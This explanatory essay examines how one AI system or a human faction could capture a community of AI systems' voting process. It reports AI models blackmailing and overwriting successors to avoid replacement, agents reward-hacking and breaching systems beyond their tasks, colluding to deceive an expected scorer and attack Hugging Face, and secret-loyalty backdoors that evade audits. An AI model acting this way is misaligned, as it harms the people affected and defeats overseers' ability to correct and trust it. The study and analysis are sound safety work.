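# How one AI system could come to dominate a community of AI systems, and which rules could prevent it

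## The claim that one AI system could take over a community's decisions

A community of AI systems is a group of AI systems, often with people among them, that interact under common rules. The members may be programs that sell services to one another, assistants that negotiate for their owners, or computers that jointly keep a blockchain (a shared ledger without a central operator). The community's shared decision process is the procedure it uses to make decisions that bind all members, such as which transactions count or whom to expel. Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2022) warned in *A Liquid Democracy System for Human-Computer Societies* that a single AI system could take over that process. They were affiliated with SingularityNET, a foundation behind a decentralised marketplace for AI services, so their warning concerned something they were building themselves.

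Small communities of this kind already exist. According to 虎嗅网's *AI社会实验* (2026), a Chinese news report, the New York company Emergence AI set up five identical simulated towns with ten AI agents in each. Every town started with the same five-article constitution, and the agents voted on changes to the laws, which any of them could propose. In the town where all ten agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude, they made 58 proposals in fifteen days and cast 332 votes, 98 percent of them in favour.

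Dominance is the position of a member that can settle the community's decisions whatever the others want. Capture is the act of bringing a shared decision process under the control of one member or faction. Suppose five AI systems, A to E, have voting weights (the share of the total vote that each casts) of 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8, and the quota (the total weight a proposal needs to pass) is anything above 50. A is the largest member but does not dominate, because its 40 falls short of the quota, while B, C and D together have 52 and can pass what A opposes. If A gains lasting control of D's 12, it controls 52, and B, C and E can neither pass nor block anything. A has then captured the process and become dominant. B, C and D could also capture the process as a bloc, without any one of them being dominant.

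### From a voting rule to a takeover

The argument begins with a general problem in distributed systems, whose members must agree on one version of the record without knowing in advance which of the others they can trust. Computer scientists call this the Byzantine Generals Problem, in which participants of unknown loyalty vote and the disloyal ones may work together. Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2018), in *A Reputation System for Artificial Societies*, observed that blockchains address it with weighted voting, and that each voting rule is in effect a guess about which measurable quality of a member goes with trustworthiness. A community needs some such rule. The 2022 paper adds, rather sweepingly, that human history has produced no reliable form of lasting democratic consensus to copy it from.

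Kolonin and colleagues argue that the existing rules reward force or money. Under Proof-of-Work, a member votes with its computing power, and an alliance that gathers more than 51 percent of that power, even briefly, can decide as it likes. They liken this to rule by the strongest in ancient societies. Under Proof-of-Stake, a member votes with the money it has put at stake. Wealthier members gain more influence, which brings them more wealth, until one member or class of members can take over. The Russian version of the paper, *Репутационная система для онлайн-сообществ* (Колонин, Герцель and colleagues, 2018), says that whoever has concentrated enough money can sway the consensus purely in a private interest. *Extending Liquid Rank Toward Multi-Source Reputation Aggregation* (2026), which continues this line of work, makes the same complaint about cryptocurrency schemes that grant one vote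 per token.

Some blockchains try to soften rule by money with Delegated Proof-of-Stake, in which the holders of large stakes appoint delegates who govern for the rest. In 2018 the only objection to this was that it leaves the system "manually controlled", but by 2022 that objection had become central to the argument. Kolonin and colleagues reasoned that people choose delegates by hand, while AI communities will operate at speeds that people, with their limited capabilities, cannot control, so the only available correction fails in communities of AI systems. An AI system may then quickly take over the consensus of such a community, which operates fast under a rule that favours force or money. That system could itself be hostile, or the people who manage it could be using it for a human minority.

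In 2018, the claim was that an alliance or a rich member could take over a community's decisions. *Generalized Reputation Computation Ontology and Temporal Graph Architecture* (Kolonin, 2019) instead describes a takeover by a group that concentrates power or money, possibly a minority with goals hostile to the majority. The 2022 paper makes a similar argument, with an AI system in place of the group.

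Under majority rule, whoever holds most of the voting weight has control, and few would dispute that computing power and money can become concentrated among a few owners. The argument about speed is less certain. People can control their delegates without voting on every decision, as long as they can remove a delegate in time. How quickly they must be able to do so depends on how much damage a delegate can do between elections. Kolonin and colleagues don't estimate the speed required or the possible damage.

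The argument also leaves out a step before its conclusion. Its premises establish that anyone with enough computing power or money can take over, but an AI system would first have to get these. In the example community, A has a weight of 40, and the argument leaves out where the missing weight would come from. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a study of AI agents and blockchains, suggests one answer that doesn't require hostility. If users may pass their votes to an AI agent they consider well informed, and votes received this way can be passed on again, a single capable agent could end up with the votes of very many people. As a remedy, Kolonin and colleagues themselves propose Proof-of-Reputation, a rule that gives members weight based on the ratings they earn from other members.

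### Whose goals the dominant system serves

In both dangers described in the 2022 paper by Kolonin and colleagues, one AI system takes over the community, but what drives that system differs. In the hostile-AI scenario, the dominant system pursues its own goals against the majority of the AI systems or against the humans whom the community is supposed to serve. The two groups need not be harmed at the same time. For example, system A could deprive B, C and E of resources for a long time before any person noticed a loss.

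In the faction scenario, the dominant system serves a minority of its human controllers in ways that harm the majority. The system may work exactly as its operators intend, since such a minority would want a perfectly obedient system.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has a formula that makes the difference more exact. An AI system that serves private interests, writes Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, could rank outcomes by a weighted sum of what its owners want:

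$$U(x)=\sum_{d} c(d)\,u_d(x), \qquad \sum_{d} c(d)=1$$

Here $u_d(x)$ is the value that owner $d$ places on outcome $x$, and $c(d)$ is the weight the system gives to that owner, for instance in proportion to shares held. Suppose a system has ten owners. Two hold 35 percent of the shares each, and the other eight split the remaining 30 percent. One outcome is worth 1 to each of the two large owners and 0 to the others, and the alternative has the reverse values. If the system weights owners by their shares, it picks the first outcome, which scores 0.7 against 0.3. With equal weights, that outcome would lose by 0.2 to 0.8. In the faction scenario the weights are very unequal, and in Hibbard's extreme case one person has all of the weight. A hostile system may not fit the formula under any choice of weights, because its goals may not be a mixture of anybody's wishes.

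Hibbard thinks a war between AI and humanity is less likely than a small group using AI to gain power over everyone else. Kolonin and colleagues raise a similar concern to explain their interest in distributed communities. They write that centralised AI systems, and even decentralised ones, may come to serve a few powerful people who have full control of them.

An outside observer may be unable to tell which scenario is happening. Suppose that A, with D's votes, passes a proposal by 52 to 48 to move most of the example community's computing power to one company's servers. A might vote this way to gather resources for its own ends, or because its largest owner also owns the servers and asked for the transfer. The vote count and the immediate beneficiary would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the observer would need to see the instructions A received or know something about how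 A decided to vote.

This difficulty already arises in a milder form on real platforms. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. They concluded that its public traces are not enough to determine how much the agents decide for themselves and how much their users steer them.

It matters whether the danger comes from A or from its controllers, because the same rule may not protect against both. A rule that lets the controllers correct or replace A at will protects against a hostile A, but it helps the controllers if they are the danger.

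### One decision-maker or many

The claim follows an older discussion about whether one power should decide at all. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers would include preventing any internal or external threat to its own supremacy and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, meant the term broadly, to include a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart, and a democratic world republic.

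Whether a community is a singleton is therefore a separate question from whether one member dominates it. A community of people and AI systems that governed the whole world by a fair vote would be a singleton in which no member dominates. An AI system that dominates a small trading platform is far from being a singleton as long as the platform's operator can switch it off.

Bostrom saw advantages in a good singleton, which could end arms races and other contests that independent powers may be unable to stop among themselves. But if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. A badly governed state may fall behind its neighbours, lose people to them, or take in better ideas from them, but a singleton has no neighbours. A bad singleton might also last forever, if surveillance and similar technologies let it suppress every challenge from within. Bostrom still thought it more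 likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton.

The alternative is to have many AI systems of comparable strength, balanced so that no single system decides everything. Hibbard calls the choice between one system and many "a real dilemma". The interactions of many superintelligent systems would be so hard to predict that nobody could be confident they would help people. A single system would have absolute power over humanity, and whoever had access to it would be greatly tempted to abuse that power.

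On Hibbard's account, neither having many AI systems nor sharing one looks stable. Systems that serve different owners might find that competition endangers the people they serve, pool their models of the world and negotiate a common utility function (the scale on which they rank outcomes). They would then be one system for most purposes. Even if one shared system were better, rival companies and nations might fail to agree on it, and those barely able to build their own might neglect its ethics in order to have one at all. Hibbard leaves open whether many systems are safer than one.

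In *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, a January 2026 workshop paper, Inoue sorts these possibilities using Aristotle's classification of constitutions by how many people rule and for whose benefit. Inoue applies the scheme to the singleton, to a multipolar world in which a few states or companies use their AI systems to compete with one another, and to an "ecosystem" of interdependent AI systems, people and firms.

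| Who rules | For the common benefit | For the rulers' own benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One (singleton) | Monarchy, philosopher king | Tyranny |
| Few (multipolar) | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Many (ecosystem) | Polity, timocracy | Mob rule |

Inoue thinks competition will push the multipolar case towards oligarchy and rates its good form highly improbable. He considers the ecosystem the most promising case, because systems that need one another have a reason to keep the whole network stable. This is plausible, but it assumes that the systems do need one another, and the system to worry about is one that no longer needs the others.

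The typology shows that breaking up a dominant system does not guarantee government for the common good, because a few or many rulers can also rule for themselves. Discussions of takeovers often miss this. The typology is less useful for telling the two scenarios apart, since Inoue counts an AI system, or the organisation that controls it, as one ruler. A hostile machine and an obedient machine with selfish owners are then both tyrannies. If one counts the owners instead, the faction scenario is an oligarchy that uses the AI system as a tool.

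### What anyone has seen so far

Kolonin and colleagues argue that one AI system could take over a community's decisions, but they cite no community where this has happened. Their tests measure how well computed reputations match human judgements of accounts on Steemit, a blockchain-based social network, and how much money honest buyers lose to fraudulent sellers in a simulated marketplace. Good results on these tests are useful, but they are not evidence that a takeover is likely.

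Communities of AI systems may not fully exist yet. Lee and colleagues set four conditions for an AI agent society: members with their own objectives, shared rules, real autonomy, and a large population whose interactions last and develop. They find that existing systems meet only some of these conditions. Inoue describes her three futures as thought experiments.

Something closer to a capture happened in one of the Emergence AI towns, the one that mixed models from four companies. 虎嗅网 reports that two agents running on Google's Gemini formed an alliance, took power and burned down public institutions before they fell out with each other. By the end, three of the ten agents were alive. Voting had not completely broken down, since a ballot expelled one of the two, Mira, who cast the deciding vote. This is weak evidence of what one system could do in a community with working rules, because the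 simulation's laws had no binding force and two agents took power rather than one.

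## The first scenario: a system that turns against other AIs or humans

A dominant AI system may turn against other AI systems or humans simply because they are in the way of its goals, even if it doesn't hate them. Researchers have proposed several explanations of how a system could come to have such goals. The explanations matter to a community because they differ on who the victims would be. Some imply that a system would have reasons to turn on anyone, while one implies that AI systems will side with one another against people.

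### Goals mislearned in training

Developers train many AI systems by having a grader score their attempts at a task and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. But the grader measures only a stand-in for what the developers want, so a system can sometimes score well by doing something else, which researchers call reward hacking. If training rewards this behaviour, the system will repeat it more often. It may also do so in situations it wasn't trained on, in which case it has learned a goal its developers never intended.

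Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes a boat-racing program that scored more points by circling the same three targets and crashing into other boats than by finishing the course. OpenAI published more worrying examples in a technical report of August 2026. One agent, asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original, found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward for doing so. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, although its interface had no way to set one. It took control of the machine and changed the time from there. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over the course of one training run.

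One can object that a system may cheat on a test to get a high score without being hostile to anyone. Developers can also repair their graders, as OpenAI says it has done for the vast majority of the hacks it has observed. Behavior also depends heavily on the setting. When OpenAI later tested how readily its models would compromise computer systems outside their task, running the models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100.

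The objection is right about the motive, but the motive makes little difference to the owner of the computers. Developers can fix only the hacks they notice, and OpenAI found some of these by searching old training records after something had gone wrong. It is also not always clear what to fix, because a clever shortcut is often what a user wants.

### Power as a means to other ends

A system could also seek power to achieve a harmless goal. A system that plans well enough will notice that almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and access, and that it can reach hardly any goal once it is switched off. Hendrycks adds that a system may last longer if it makes itself inconvenient to remove, for instance by becoming part of its operator's daily business.

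However, power may be useful without being worth the trouble. Getting it takes time and risks discovery, and a system with a narrow task may do better to just work on the task. So the argument holds only if the ordinary route is blocked or much worse, which is often the case when tasks are difficult. If a task is impossible, working on it honestly achieves nothing, and even a risky attempt to gain access starts to look attractive by comparison. OpenAI observed something similar in its agents, which were more likely to go out of bounds the harder the task was and the longer they could reason about it.

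### Selection among competing agents

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition would make hostile systems spread, something neither of the previous two arguments explains. Natural selection operates, even without genes, wherever individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet these conditions because developers build many kinds, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

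The other half of Hendrycks's argument is that selection tends to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He compares an agent that never breaks the law with one that only avoids getting caught. The second has all the first one's options and more, so it will sometimes do better, and firms will adopt it more often.

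A small advantage of this kind can produce dominance. In the example community, A starts with 40 of the 100 votes. Suppose that voting weight follows the business each member wins, and that A's looser rules let its business grow by a tenth more per round than everyone else's. After $n$ rounds its share is

$$s_n=\frac{40\cdot 1.1^{\,n}}{40\cdot 1.1^{\,n}+60}$$

This comes to 49.4 percent after four rounds and 51.8 percent after five. A then passes the quota without plotting against anyone. The result assumes that systems gain weight when they succeed, a rule the community is free to reject.

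One objection is that people do the selecting, so developers could copy only the friendly systems, as breeders have done with dogs. Hendrycks answers that competition takes this choice away, because even if some developers are careful, others will build less scrupulous systems that beat theirs. His evidence is the move from programs with explicit rules, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to systems that perform better but that people understand less well. This is evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that they would accept a system that harms its customers. Hendrycks gives a better answer when he remarks that appearing useful can be enough for people to adopt a system, because then the customers themselves select for deception.

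Others object that evolution also produces cooperation. Hendrycks agrees but doubts that humans would benefit. Animals and people help those who can return the favour, but people could offer little to AI systems far more capable than they are. Animals also help their kin. Selection favours this when $rb>c$, where $r$ is the degree of relatedness, $b$ the benefit to the relative and $c$ the cost to the helper. Because $r$ is close to 1 for two copies of one AI model and close to 0 for an AI system and a human, selection would make AI systems favour one another. Hendrycks doesn't rely on moral insight to protect people either, since the systems would have to discover moral truths, those truths would have to be good for humans, and the systems would have to act on them.

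On this account humans are the likelier victims. But Hendrycks also warns that unchecked evolution could lock AI systems into perpetual conflict with each other. Both predictions could hold if the systems form groups that are kind to their own members and vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzee troops are. Whether AI systems fight each other would then depend largely on where the groups divide. If A and B are copies of one model and C, D and E come from rival companies, we can't assume that all five would regard one another as kin.

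### What a system would gain by attacking its peers

People can switch a system off or retrain it, which gives a system with unwanted goals a reason to deceive or disable them. Other AI systems are also obstacles, because they can outvote it, compete with it for resources, and perhaps notice what it is doing sooner than a person would.

How much A gains by disabling a peer depends on how the community counts votes. If a proposal needs a majority of the votes still present, A has to disable only B to be able to pass proposals alone, because it then holds 40 of the remaining 75 votes, or 53 percent. If a proposal still needs more than half of the original 100 votes, A can pass no more than before. But the others have only 35 votes left and can't pass anything without A's support, so A can now block any proposal.

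Deceiving a member doesn't remove it, so the others have no disappearance to ask about. If A misleads D into voting its way, A controls 52 votes, but only while D stays misled. If A absorbed B by taking over its computers, customers and voting weight, A would have 65 votes and keep them. Hibbard suggests that rival systems might agree to merge. A voluntary merger of A and B would produce the same total, which may still worry the remaining members.

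If A attacks a peer, it also loses any help that peer could have given it. Where peers have useful skills or information, a system with hostile goals towards humans might prefer to recruit them.

### Tests in which a model's goal is under threat

Experimenters have tried to provoke hostile behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave sixteen models from several developers access to the email of an invented firm. In one version, the model reads that an executive plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. In a more extreme version, the executive is stuck in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model can cancel the emergency alert. Most of the models were willing to cancel it.

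Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is evidence against the idea that models behave badly in tests because they recognise them as fiction. A more serious weakness of the tests is that Anthropic designed the scenarios to leave the models hardly any other way to protect their goals. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a system would face such a choice in practice.

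Fewer studies have examined harm to another AI system. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., Apollo Research, 2024) describes tests in which models discovered that a new model with a different goal was about to replace them. In some runs, a model copied what it took to be its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) over the new model. This is a fairly clear case of an AI system disabling another to protect a goal, though the researchers had again constructed the situation.

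### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents did something hostile that no experimenter had planned, during an OpenAI test called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent must use one specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the full extent of its models' abilities. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents came to discuss with one another.

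The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They base their claims about what an agent believed or wanted on that reasoning.

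On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files to this message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

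Within hours of opening the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags. But according to METR's reconstruction, they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by a forbidden route. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could simply have handed in their flags. Instead they spent days on ways to fool the scorer they expected, and they broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about it.

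METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons: 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 66 wanted shared infrastructure or login details more generally. METR had no time to check these labels closely, so the exact numbers are uncertain. OpenAI says more simply that the agents wanted to find the solutions. On either account, the agents were not aiming to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, likewise told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

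The transcripts that METR examined are hard to reconcile with Fortune's suggestion a few weeks earlier, in July, that the models may not have considered their work cheating. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part in the attack. METR describes only one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

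The attack spread through imitation more than through orders. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and another did the same and posted it on the board. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. Only 25 of the 100 agents in METR's sample mentioned an assignment or a division of labour among their reasons.

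Some agents still acted as organisers. One with an unusually large budget took over the notes of the board's founder and directed hundreds of others in projects to deceive the scorer. While active, it sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board. It had only a secondary part in the attack on Hugging Face, where other agents coordinated the work and assigned participants to specific parts of it. The agents also developed their own rules for putting work on hold, naming an owner for a shared resource, and vetoing a plan. When one agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher for access to his data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first gave it up. In another case, an agent allowed about forty seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

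The episode best supports the argument from mislearned goals. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate through an official tool, but later found that models had also learned in training to use improvised channels, and that training then reinforced this habit. The evidence on power-seeking is more mixed. The agents did collect access they had no immediate use for, but some gave up their own existence surprisingly easily. In several experiments that could end an agent's run, recruiters on the board enlisted volunteers who had little budget left and pressured those who hesitated. One agent was willing to accept "permadeath", as it was called on the board. A system that seeks power for its own goal should resist this, unless its goal has become the success of the group.

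This is also the closest the agents came to hostility towards other AI systems. They used each other as test subjects, accidentally impersonated each other and sometimes overwrote each other's work. METR noticed no free-riding, and many agents wrote that they wanted to help their peers.

METR's evidence has gaps. OpenAI limited the inquiry to a short period around the attack and could remove non-public information from the text. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes the limited period. METR had so much material that it had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that this model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had lied.

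### Many copies of one model

No single agent dominated the others. The busiest organiser sent a tenth of the assignments, and these were requests that other agents could refuse or put off. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's most important coordinators, but others stayed active in Hugging Face's systems until the company locked them out on the 13th.

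The answer changes if one counts models. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of a single internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed that agents often understood cryptic messages at once, possibly because the sender and the reader were the same or similar AI systems with similar tasks. But each agent had its own memory and budget. The agents argued, made conflicting plans, and eventually began signing messages cryptographically because they couldn't be sure who was writing.

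For a shared decision process, what matters is how often the copies would vote alike. Suppose that A, C and E in the example community are copies of one model, with 63 votes between them. If they agree on every proposal, B and D are as powerless as they would be against a single member with 63. If the copies disagree as often as strangers do, their common origin gives them no special power. Agreement can also vary with the question. The agents were close to unanimous about joining the attack, yet one could still talk another out of sending an email. (One actor that secretly runs several accounts is a different problem, since there the agreement is deliberate.)

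A high rate of joining does not prove that the agents acted together because they were copies. They had all read the same board, many had similar impossible tasks, and agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol joined too. Separating these causes would require giving the same tasks and board to agents built on unrelated models, and METR's inquiry included no such comparison. Until someone runs one, a cautious community would treat copies of one model as a likely bloc, because they would all share any bad habit the model learned in training.

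The incident showed that a large bloc of agents can form within days, without permission and without a ruler, and act against people. The bloc's gains can also outlast it. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents built on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems. The incident was not a capture, because the board had no vote that bound its members, and the humans who lost control of their computers were not members with votes to override.

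## The second scenario: a system that serves a minority of its human controllers

Training that better prevents a system from learning the wrong goals would not help in the faction scenario, because the problem there is that only a few of the controllers give the orders. It could make the problem worse, since a faction can do more with an obedient system than with an unreliable one.

A minority can sometimes decide for a whole community even if every system faithfully represents its own people. Suppose 100 people control the example community's five systems in proportion to each system's votes, so that 40 people control A, 25 control B, and so on. Each system casts all its votes the way most of its people want. Then 21 of A's people and 7 of D's can pass a proposal that the other 72 people oppose. Elections by district have the same weakness, but AI might reduce the number of people needed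 from 28 to one or two.

The fullest account of how that could happen is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which is about states. It examines how a small group could seize a country with AI systems that surpass the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons. It doesn't claim that the systems of 2025 could do this. It names three risk factors: AI systems that are openly loyal to an institution's leaders, AI systems that are secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. Each has a counterpart in a community that votes, even though such a community differs from a country with an army.

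### Subordinates who cannot refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and all of them can refuse. Forethought argues that advanced AI would remove this check, because a leader could replace them with systems that obey only him.

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Essays*, give an example from Russian television. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Channel One, burst onto the set of the evening news with a sign against the war in Ukraine. In October 2024 Margarita Simonyan, one of Russia's chief propagandists, told an interviewer that a growing number of her network's presenters were generated by AI. The network does not have to worry that these presenters will protest against the war as Ovsyannikova did.

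Cooperation also matters after a takeover. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. He thinks a government with sufficiently powerful AI might replace the people who no longer want to cooperate.

In a community of AI systems, the subordinates are the people an owner relies on to cast votes. Suppose that thirty employees of the company behind A used to read each proposal, argue about it and enter the vote. An employee who found a vote improper could refuse, warn the other members or resign. If A now reads the proposals and votes by itself, the director can decide how 40 votes are cast with one instruction, and A is the only one left who could object.

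### Open loyalty to a leader

An AI system can end up loyal to a leader even if nobody is planning a coup when it is trained. Forethought describes a company that replaces its senior engineers with an AI system and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management argues successfully that these would harm productivity. In another scenario, a government rushes to deploy military robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Leaders like systems that obey them, much of their authority is legitimate, and it is hard to specify in advance exactly when a system should stop obeying.

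Davidson told AXRP that a president who takes this route can do everything openly by claiming a right to command. He thinks the US Constitution clearly aims to limit the president's control of the military. But its drafters did not consider robot armies, and he isn't confident that the text would forbid one that obeys only the president.

Something similar could happen in the example community if the directors of A and D each openly give their system orders, bypassing its other controllers. If the two directors agree, they have 52 votes, so two people can do what took 28 in the earlier example. Because the directors act openly, B, C and E can see what is happening. They can bargain with D, whose 12 votes A's director needs, or demand a higher quota while they still have the votes to get one. But everyone may get used to the arrangement, because each director seems only to be running his own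 system.

### Secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI developer, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign power could also be behind it. An executive whose company has handed its research over to obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, perhaps several times before an army or a ministry tests the system it is buying.

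Suppose that B, C and D in the example community belong to three separate owners but run on models from the same developer, whose chief executive has made all of the models secretly loyal to himself. He then controls 52 votes without being a member. The owners are real, independent and deceived, unlike when one person runs three accounts, so a check of who owns which member would find nothing wrong.

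The loyal members may not need a majority. Davidson thinks a military coup succeeds by convincing everyone that it has already succeeded. If 10 percent of an automated army were secretly loyal and the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis, he thinks the 10 percent would be enough. Whether this applies to a vote depends on how the community counts abstentions. If it counts only the votes cast, and a confused dispute leads A, B and C to abstain, D wins against E by 12 to 8. If a proposal needs more than half of all votes, D's 12 votes are not enough.

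A faction could also influence the people who rate the voting members instead of the members themselves. In a community that weights members by their ratings, many people would presumably ask an AI assistant which member had done good work. If the assistants secretly favoured A, A's weight could grow past 50, and each person would still believe the rating was their own opinion.

### An experiment with a hidden loyalty

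*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested how hard such a loyalty is to find. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to be loyal to one politician. When a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model encourages the user, even towards violence or sabotage. Otherwise it behaves like an ordinary assistant. In new conversations that met the condition, each model encouraged the user about 70 percent of the time. When the user wanted to help a different politician, it did so in at most one conversation in 100.

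Lamerton and Roger then audited the models as an outsider would, by exchanging text with them but not looking inside. They used five techniques:

- They asked the model directly about its loyalty.
- They wrote the opening of the model's answer, so that it would continue a confession.
- They did the same with a hidden scratchpad in which the model plans its answer.
- They dropped the chat format and had the model continue a sentence about an assistant with a secret loyalty.
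- They opened a conversation and let the model write both sides, so that it questioned itself.

Each technique got 30 attempts per model at each of five levels of prior knowledge. The table gives the percentage of all 150 attempts that revealed the loyalty.

| Level: what the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
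| 2: models can also have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: level 2, plus what activates this loyalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4: level 2, plus whom this loyalty favours | 4.7 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 5: both the activating condition and the beneficiary | 4.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 |

Auditors who knew what activated the loyalty, but not whom it favoured, still found nothing. Petri, an automated auditor that plays out whole test scenarios, did little better. Up to level 4, its scores for the loyal models were about the same as for untouched ones. At level 5, human readers saw the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of Petri's conversations with the three models. But they also saw similar behaviour in 70 percent of its conversations with the untouched 1.5-billion model, which had no loyalty to anyone.

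The percentages understate the auditors' ability in one respect, because an auditor might need only one success, and the 3.3 percent rate at level 4 means five in 150 attempts. However, Lamerton and Roger could recognise a success because they already knew the answer. The AI model that screened the results for them flagged 106 apparent revelations, and 35 of these were false alarms. Models often invent secret loyalties under this kind of questioning, so an auditor who didn't know the answer would have had to guess which confessions were real.

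A community could list everyone who owns or built one of its members and test each member for loyalty to each person on the list, since it helps to know whom to suspect. Lamerton and Roger think such a search could work in principle but would be expensive. With 20 suspects, 10 possible activating conditions and 20 runs for each combination, it would require 4,000 runs per member. The activating condition could also be rare. For example, D might vote independently for years and follow A only on a proposal to lower the quota.

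Inspecting the training data worked better. Another AI model rated how worrying the conversations were in random samples of 100 from the training data. When one conversation in eight was there to create the loyalty, five of the seven worst-rated conversations were of that kind. When only one in 32 was, one of the three worst-rated was. These numbers are tiny, but a single correct alarm would be enough to start an investigation. However, a member who rents a model from a developer rarely gets to see the training data, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might disguise it.

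The models were small, and the loyalty was narrow and rather crude. The experiment supports the claim that such a loyalty can survive ordinary questioning. Methods that examine a model's inner workings might have found it, and Lamerton and Roger encourage others to try them.

Davidson himself doubts that a company could easily keep a secret loyalty hidden. Someone may test a stored model five years later with a method that didn't exist at the time. Employees may run their own tests, and there will be records of the training data. A company may not know until quite late whether it can get away with a secret loyalty, and the risk of exposure may deter it.

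Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, objected that a faction whose model can hide its loyalties from auditors should wonder whether the model is hiding something from the faction too. Davidson was not convinced, because the developer could teach the model to pass outsiders' tests while keeping better tests secret from it. He also expects secret loyalties to become feasible before models can scheme unaided, since a large research effort could go into creating them, whereas a scheming model would have to work out everything by itself. Still, he agreed that a company worried about hostile AI would hesitate to spread its systems widely enough for a coup. If the company spreads them anyway and they turn out to be hostile, the faction scenario becomes the hostile-AI scenario.

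### Grok and the views of its owner

A model can also favour its owner without anyone having hidden a loyalty in it. In February 2025, users of Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had added it without approval. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a theme of Musk's posts, in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation.

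In July, the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. He saw it search for Musk's posts on the subject before it answered. Willison found no instruction that would explain this and thought it was probably unintended. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, so it looked up what Musk or the company had said to align itself with them. xAI then changed the instructions.

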